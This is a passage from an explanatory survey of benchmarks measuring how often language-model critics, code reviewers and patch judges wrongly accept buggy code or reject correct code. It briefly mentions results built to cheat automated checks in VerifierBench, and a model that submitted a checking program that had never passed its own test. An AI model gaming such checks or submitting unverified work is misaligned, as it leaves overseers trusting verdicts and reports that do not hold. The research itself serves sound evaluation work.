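Ambiguous task descriptions can also cause false rejections. With the simplest prompt, all five of Jin and Chen's critics rejected correct programs more often on MBPP than on HumanEval. MBPP is known to contain ambiguous descriptions, which were repaired in a later version, MBPP+. A critic that interprets a task in another reasonable way can reject the reference solution, and the study counts this as a false rejection.

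Critics reject many correct short functions. False alarms can build up over a long solution, but that can't explain these rejections. Shortness may help keep false acceptance low, because a short function has few places where a bug could go unnoticed.

A proof also differs from a program in that it contains an argument for its own correctness, and critics sometimes repeat a flawed argument and approve the proof. A bare function contains no such argument, so a critic that can't work out why the function is correct may be more likely to reject it. The effect of the "correct code" comment fits this explanation, but no study here tests it directly.

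### Reasoning models that don't run the code

In *Beyond the Verdict* (October 2026), Deng, Li and colleagues tested much stronger models on harder programs. Their benchmark, USACO-Judge, contains 900 solutions to 39 problems from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad. Five language models and five human competitors wrote the solutions, so the errors are natural. One third of the programs are correct.

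The table covers the 630 programs from the harder contests. The critics read each program once and could not run it. The false acceptance rates follow from the accuracy and the share of correct programs accepted.

| Critic | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3% to 10% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 15% | 47% |
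| Kimi K2.5 | 25% | 31% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 25% | 50% |

Opus 4.8 has a range because its published figures do not match, which could happen if some runs ended without a verdict. All six critics rejected correct programs at a higher rate than they accepted wrong ones. But on programs from the easier contests, GPT-5.5 rejected 3% of the correct ones and accepted about 7% of the wrong ones.

Deng and colleagues also asked each critic for an input on which the program fails, to distinguish critics that can find faults from those that simply reject most programs. They used 1,046 faulty programs that had passed a contest site's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. GPT-5.5 rejected 90% of these programs and produced a working counterexample for 77%. The much smaller Qwen3.6-35B rejected 88% but produced a working counterexample for only 11%. Its rejection rate looks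 almost as good as GPT-5.5's only because every program in this set is faulty. It also rejected three quarters of the correct programs from the harder Olympiad contests.

Long reasoning does help critics choose between programs. In *CodeJudgeBench*, critics without it picked the correct program from a pair less than 60% of the time, little better than guessing, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which uses it, was right 82% of the time. But when ten open critics with long reasoning scored each program separately from 1 to 5, both programs got the same score in between 37% and 60% of the pairs. A critic that can pick the better of two programs may therefore still not notice that the other is wrong.

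Campos and colleagues asked two open models for one-word verdicts on programs and tested several ways to predict whether a verdict was right. Such predictions could help users decide when to trust a model. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, a classifier trained on the model's internal activations did better than the model's confidence, measured as the probability it assigned to its own answer, even in a new programming language. The advantage did not carry over consistently to the other model, gpt-oss-20b, or to a new benchmark.

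Predicting whether the program itself was correct worked better on a new benchmark, but largely because the methods recognized problems that the model tends to fail. They were much worse at telling correct from wrong attempts at the same problem. Verdicts on larger software can be even less reliable. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* that coding agents judged implementations in real projects correctly only 53% of the time.

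### When the labels are wrong

In most of these studies, a program counts as correct if it passes a fixed set of tests. If every list in the tests for the rainfall function ended with a dry day, the faulty version would pass. A critic that accepted it would then be scored as right, and one that found the bug would be scored as wrongly rejecting a correct program.

Early benchmarks had few tests. HumanEval averages 7.7 per task and MBPP has three, according to *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, have 80 and 35 times as many, and *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) gives an example of a task whose original test inputs are too short to expose a wrong solution. In *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, every model's score fell as the researchers ran more of the tests. *Scaling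 Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a program that passed all of a benchmark's tests but failed on a model-written input.

The effect on a critic's measured error rate can be large. Let w be the share of programs labelled correct that are actually wrong. Then

measured false rejection rate = (1 − w) × true false rejection rate + w × TNR

Suppose a critic rejects 5% of correct programs and 90% of wrong ones. If a tenth of the programs labelled correct are actually wrong because weak tests passed them, the critic's measured false rejection rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 90%, or 13.5%. Weak tests therefore lower the measured scores of the best critics the most.

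Weak tests are a less likely explanation for Jin and Chen's high false rejection rates, because the correct programs in their study are the benchmarks' reference solutions, not model-written programs that happened to pass the tests. Ambiguous specifications are the bigger risk in that study.

Tests can also fail a correct program. Six of the 39 problems in USACO-Judge accept several different outputs or ask for an example that proves the answer, so Deng and colleagues wrote a special checking program for each. They also counted a program as wrong if it failed on a valid input, even if it had passed the official tests.

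The definition of a correct program also varies. In programming contests, a program that gives the right answer too slowly is wrong, so a critic is right to reject it for being slow. Jin and Chen count the same objection as an error by the critic if the specification sets no time limit.

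## Reviewing changes to real software

On a real project, a developer proposes a change, called a pull request, and someone else reviews it before it goes into the software. Coding agents now write many of these changes, and models often review them. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote, but 82% said developers still check most or all AI-written code by hand.

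### Why silence counts as acceptance

A pull request has a title, a description and a diff, which lists the lines the author added and removed, often across several files. The simplest review system gives a model this text and asks for comments. A review agent can also open other files in the project, search its history and sometimes run the code.

In both cases, the model outputs a list of problems instead of a verdict, so it implicitly accepts any code it doesn't flag. The review does nothing to stop a missed bug from reaching users, and the author can't tell whether the model checked an unflagged line and found it correct or never considered it.

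Researchers therefore measure recall, the share of real bugs that the model reports. The share it misses, 1 − recall, is the false acceptance rate for bugs. This is only an upper limit on the false acceptance rate for whole pull requests, because a review that misses the bug may still object to something else.

Precision is the share of reported problems that are real. It is related to the false rejection rate, the share of clean requests that the model objects to, but it also depends on how many requests contain bugs. Suppose a model reports 60% of bugs and wrongly objects to 25% of clean requests. If 20 of 100 requests contain one bug each, it reports 12 real bugs and raises 20 false alarms, so its precision is 37.5%. If 60 of the 100 contain a bug, it reports 36 and raises 10 false alarms, and its precision is 78%. (This ignores false alarms on the requests that do contain bugs.)

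### Comparing models with human reviewers

Nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a large program, so researchers need a substitute. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the changes that human reviewers asked for in 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. In 500 of these, reviewers had asked for at least one substantial change. The other 500 were clean, and the team had removed any request with a missed problem that someone fixed later. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the requested changes from the discussions, and two graduate students checked each request. The table shows four combinations of review tool and model.

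| Review tool and model | Recall | Precision | False alarms per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR-Review, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 16.7% | 1.1 |
| Single prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.3% | 9.9% | 1.2 |
| Agent with access to the project, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.7% | 8.3% | 2.3 |
| Prompt with output from code-analysis tools, DeepSeek-R1 | 28.4% | 3.3% | 7.6 |

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest recall of the four because it wrote about eight comments per request, but almost none of them matched anything on the list. These models are from 2025, and their precision is low partly because the benchmark counts a correct comment as a false alarm if the human reviewers did not flag the same problem.

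Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, avoided this by separating false comments from correct comments that no human had made. Eight models reviewed 100 pull requests. Given little more than the diff, they found 21% to 31% of the issues human reviewers had raised. The share of false comments ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 42% for Llama 3.3 70B. Complete review agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Devin Review, did somewhat better in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), finding about 40% of the issues.

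Human reviewers also miss bugs and raise trivial points, so Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built *CR-Bench-v2* from known bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in Python projects with known fixes. For each of 174 bugs, they found the pull request that had last changed the lines the fix touched and had models review it. The best systems, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini with a round of self-criticism, reported about a third of the bugs.

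Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, reported only 8.1% of the known bugs, although the model judges rated 78.0% of its comments useful. "Useful" here includes any constructive suggestion, a much looser standard than matching the known bug. A team that looked only at the quality of the comments would not see that the tool missed more than nine in ten of these bugs.

### Recall on bugs that developers fixed

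The most detailed evidence on current models comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). The team, from Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft, built CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 pull requests from 98 public projects in five programming languages. Each request contains a bug that a developer confirmed by fixing it.

Human reviewers pointed out half of the bugs before the code was merged, and the rest came to light later. To find the change that caused a later bug, the researchers traced the lines in its fix back to the change that had last touched them. That change may only have tidied up the lines without causing the bug, so Claude Opus 4.8 checked 1,168 of these links and kept 736. The filters in *CR-Bench-v2* don't include such a check, so some of its bugs may not be in the reviewed change, which would make the models' recall look too low.

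The researchers then read 40 of the final bugs and judged 37 of them to be concrete defects that a reviewer could have detected.

The agent gets a copy of the project, the change, and its title and description. The instructions don't mention that there is a bug. The agent ranks its findings by severity, and three models judge whether any of the top five matches the known bug.

| Review model | Bugs that human reviewers caught | Bugs that human reviewers missed | Findings per review |
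|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 47.8% | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | 3.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 2.9 |

Average recall rose from 47.7% for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to 71.9% for Opus 5 in July. Much of the latest gain comes from longer lists of findings. Opus 5 leads Opus 4.8 by about 3 points when only the top finding counts, and by about 14 when the top five count. Every request in the set contains a bug, and the study doesn't report precision, so it can't show how many more false alarms come with the longer lists.

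The human reviewers caught half of the bugs only because the researchers chose equal numbers of caught and missed bugs. The set also leaves out bugs that nobody has reported, so the false acceptance rate on all real bugs may be higher than the rate in the table.

Recall fell by up to 25.5 points on 800 pull requests from a large company's private code. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the public projects, which accounts for about a fifth of the drop. The models may also know the public projects, and even some of the later fixes, from their training data, but the study doesn't measure how much this helps.

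### Size, context and misplaced trust

Yang and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each feature of a request affects the odds that a model finds the bug, holding the other features constant. The odds were 41% lower for a request one standard deviation larger than average (on a logarithmic scale). A model that finds 60% of the bugs in average-sized requests would therefore find about 47% in these larger ones. Bugs were also harder to find in changes that mixed code, tests and settings. The size of the whole project had no clear effect.

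The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff. A model that finds half of the bugs that depend on other files or on running the program would find about 72% of the visible ones. This is an association in past data, so other differences between the requests could explain part of it.

Agents usually open the right file but often miss the bug in it. Across six leading models, 95.6% of runs opened the file with the bug and 80.2% reported some problem in it, but only 56.2% reported the actual bug. In about a quarter of the runs, then, the code's author would have received a comment on the right file about something other than the bug.

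Some of the failures came from trusting the author. In a proposed change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a condition didn't work as described in both a code comment and the change's description, but every model approved it. In a proposed change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. The comment "correct code" had a similar effect on critics of short programs.

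Running the program would expose some of these errors, but only about 8% of the agents' actions ran any code. Opus 5 ran code more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, it ran part of a video downloader on nine archived web pages and found that the new code worked on only two.

Extra review effort can raise recall, but the added cost varies widely. A prompt that asked for more complete findings, still ranked by severity, raised Opus 4.8's average recall by 5.8 points at about 10% higher cost, but did not improve Opus 5's. Merging three separate reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised recall from 57.3% to 60.8% at about three and a half times the cost. Merging reviews from three different models reached only 59.8%, as one might expect if the models tend to miss the same problems.

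It is less clear whether giving models more of the project helps. Kumar gave eight models the same code changes to review with three amounts of context: the diff with a summary, the diff with related code, and all of this with outlines of the tests. All eight scored lower with the most context than with just the diff and summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.190 to 0.122 on a combined score that rewards recall and precision and subtracts points for false comments.

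Kumar concludes that the models can't focus on the changed lines when other code surrounds them. But the prompts were only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens long, and the fullest version was meant to give only about 40% of its space to the diff, so the extra material may have pushed out some of the change. Agents that choose which files to open don't face this limit, so the result is weak evidence about them.

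### Judging patches by coding agents

A patch is a change meant to fix one reported problem. Developers of coding agents often want to judge thousands of patches quickly, but running the tests requires a working copy of each project. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested what happens when a model judges patches by reading alone.

Li collected patches from 35 versions of one simple coding agent, each running a different model or setting, for 250 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The judges saw the project's name, the problem report and the patch, but no other code. A patch counted as correct if it passed the project's tests. The table shows the median rates across the 35 versions.

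| Judge | Wrong patches accepted | Right patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

At these rates, an acceptance by Gemini 3.5 Flash multiplies the odds that a patch is right by 0.904 / 0.657, or about 1.4. If half of the patches are right, about 58% of those it accepts are right, compared with about 66% for GPT-6 Sol.

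False acceptance also rose with the strength of the agent, as it did with stronger generators in mathematics. On the same problems, wrong patches from the stronger half of the agents passed 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Li found the same pattern with eight versions of another agent, OpenHands.

This can make an upgrade look better than it is. After one change to an agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.5, its real success rate was 0.4 points lower, which is no clear change. But GPT-5 mini's verdicts showed a gain of 8.0 points, and GPT-6 Sol's showed a gain of 9.6.

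The tests could be wrong, for instance by requiring something the problem report doesn't mention. To check, Li had GPT-5.5 examine a sample of the disputed patches, with access to the official fix and the tests. It rated as correct 41 of 175 patches that had failed the tests but that most judges had accepted. It rated as incorrect 86 of 175 patches that had passed the tests but that most judges had rejected. Correcting for this lowered the average false acceptance rates by only 2 to 4 points, because GPT-5.5 still rated most of the accepted failures incorrect. GPT-5.5 may make some of the same mistakes as the judges, and no human engineer reviewed the patches.

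Li showed the three judges the agent's own final message on a random selection of patches, and false acceptance changed by less than 1.5 points for each judge. The high rates must therefore come mainly from the patches rather than from confident closing messages.

### What running the code adds

Tests give information that reading often can't, but they have to exist, and someone has to set up the project to run them. According to *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), judging a change by reading it takes fewer resources but is less reliable, and style can sway the judgment.

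A judge can get much of the benefit of running the tests by reading them instead. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), the judge could explore the whole project and see the official fix and the tests. Claude Opus 4.5's verdicts matched the actual test results 93.0% of the time, compared with 80% to 87% for models that judged in a single step. Some of the remaining errors came from assuming what a function does without tracing its code. This judge had far more help than a reviewer of new work, who has no official fix to compare with.

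For a new problem, an agent can write its own tests. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measured how well this works on 619 tasks with patches from many coding agents. Of the 12 agent set-ups, the one whose tests caught the most wrong patches rejected 88.6% of them but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones.

Its balanced accuracy is 69.4%, almost the same as the 68.9% calculated from GPT-6 Sol's median rates in Li's study. The patches differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that running self-written tests can make a judge much stricter without improving its balanced accuracy much. The strictness is still useful because acceptance by these tests multiplies the odds that a patch is right by about 4.4, compared with about 1.9 for acceptance by GPT-6 Sol.

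Passing a test doesn't prove a patch correct either. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examined 504 patches that had passed the tests for reproducing a bug. Those tests show only that the original fault no longer appears. A model judge called 219 of the patches (43.5%) invalid, for reasons that included fixes that missed the cause, new faults, and violations of the project's coding rules. Some of its objections were false. It claimed compilation errors in five patches that had compiled and passed the tests.

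### Programs that check an agent's work

A model can write a program to check results instead of judging each one itself. *VerifierBench*, an October 2026 study, tested 19 models on this. Each model gets the same instructions and environment as the agent that will do the task, but no correct solution. Its program must then distinguish correct hidden results from incorrect ones, including deliberate attempts to cheat the check. The 222 tasks involve calling software tools, changing the state of a system such as a bank's records, or repairing code.

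The main score is TPR + TNR − 100, which is Youden's J in percentage points. A program that always gives the same verdict scores 0.

| Model that wrote the programs | Right results accepted | Wrong results rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.2% | 87.1% | 22.2 |
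| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

All 19 models' programs leaned towards rejection, whereas the judges in Li's study leaned towards acceptance. Such a program usually passes a result only if it meets every condition, so one unnecessary condition is enough to fail correct work, whereas a reviewer who writes comments passes everything they don't mention. The researchers also made many of the wrong results themselves, and these may be easier for a program to reject than an agent's natural mistakes.

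In the nine models' records that *VerifierBench* analyzes in detail, between 88% and 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every result for their task. In a separate set of runs, about a third of GPT-6 Astra's programs rejected every result. Acceptance was highest for tasks that call software tools, averaging 79.2%, compared with 40.2% for code repairs and 27.7% for tasks that change a system's state.

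One of GPT-6 Astra's programs had to check that an agent had handled a request to close a credit card. The program had a list of permitted operations, but GPT-6 Astra had left out a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes. All nine correct solutions used the lookup, and the program rejected them all. GPT-6 Astra had tested the program on its own solution, which didn't use the lookup. That test never produced a pass, but the model submitted the program anyway, noting that the check was incomplete.

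In other cases, the model's checking program imposed an unnecessary condition but passed the model's own tests, because they covered only solutions that met the condition. One program for checking a code repair rejected any change in a certain folder, but every test solution changed files elsewhere. Running a new checking program on one solution known to be correct would show whether it rejects everything. Finding narrower mistakes also requires testing it on correct solutions that do the task in a different way.
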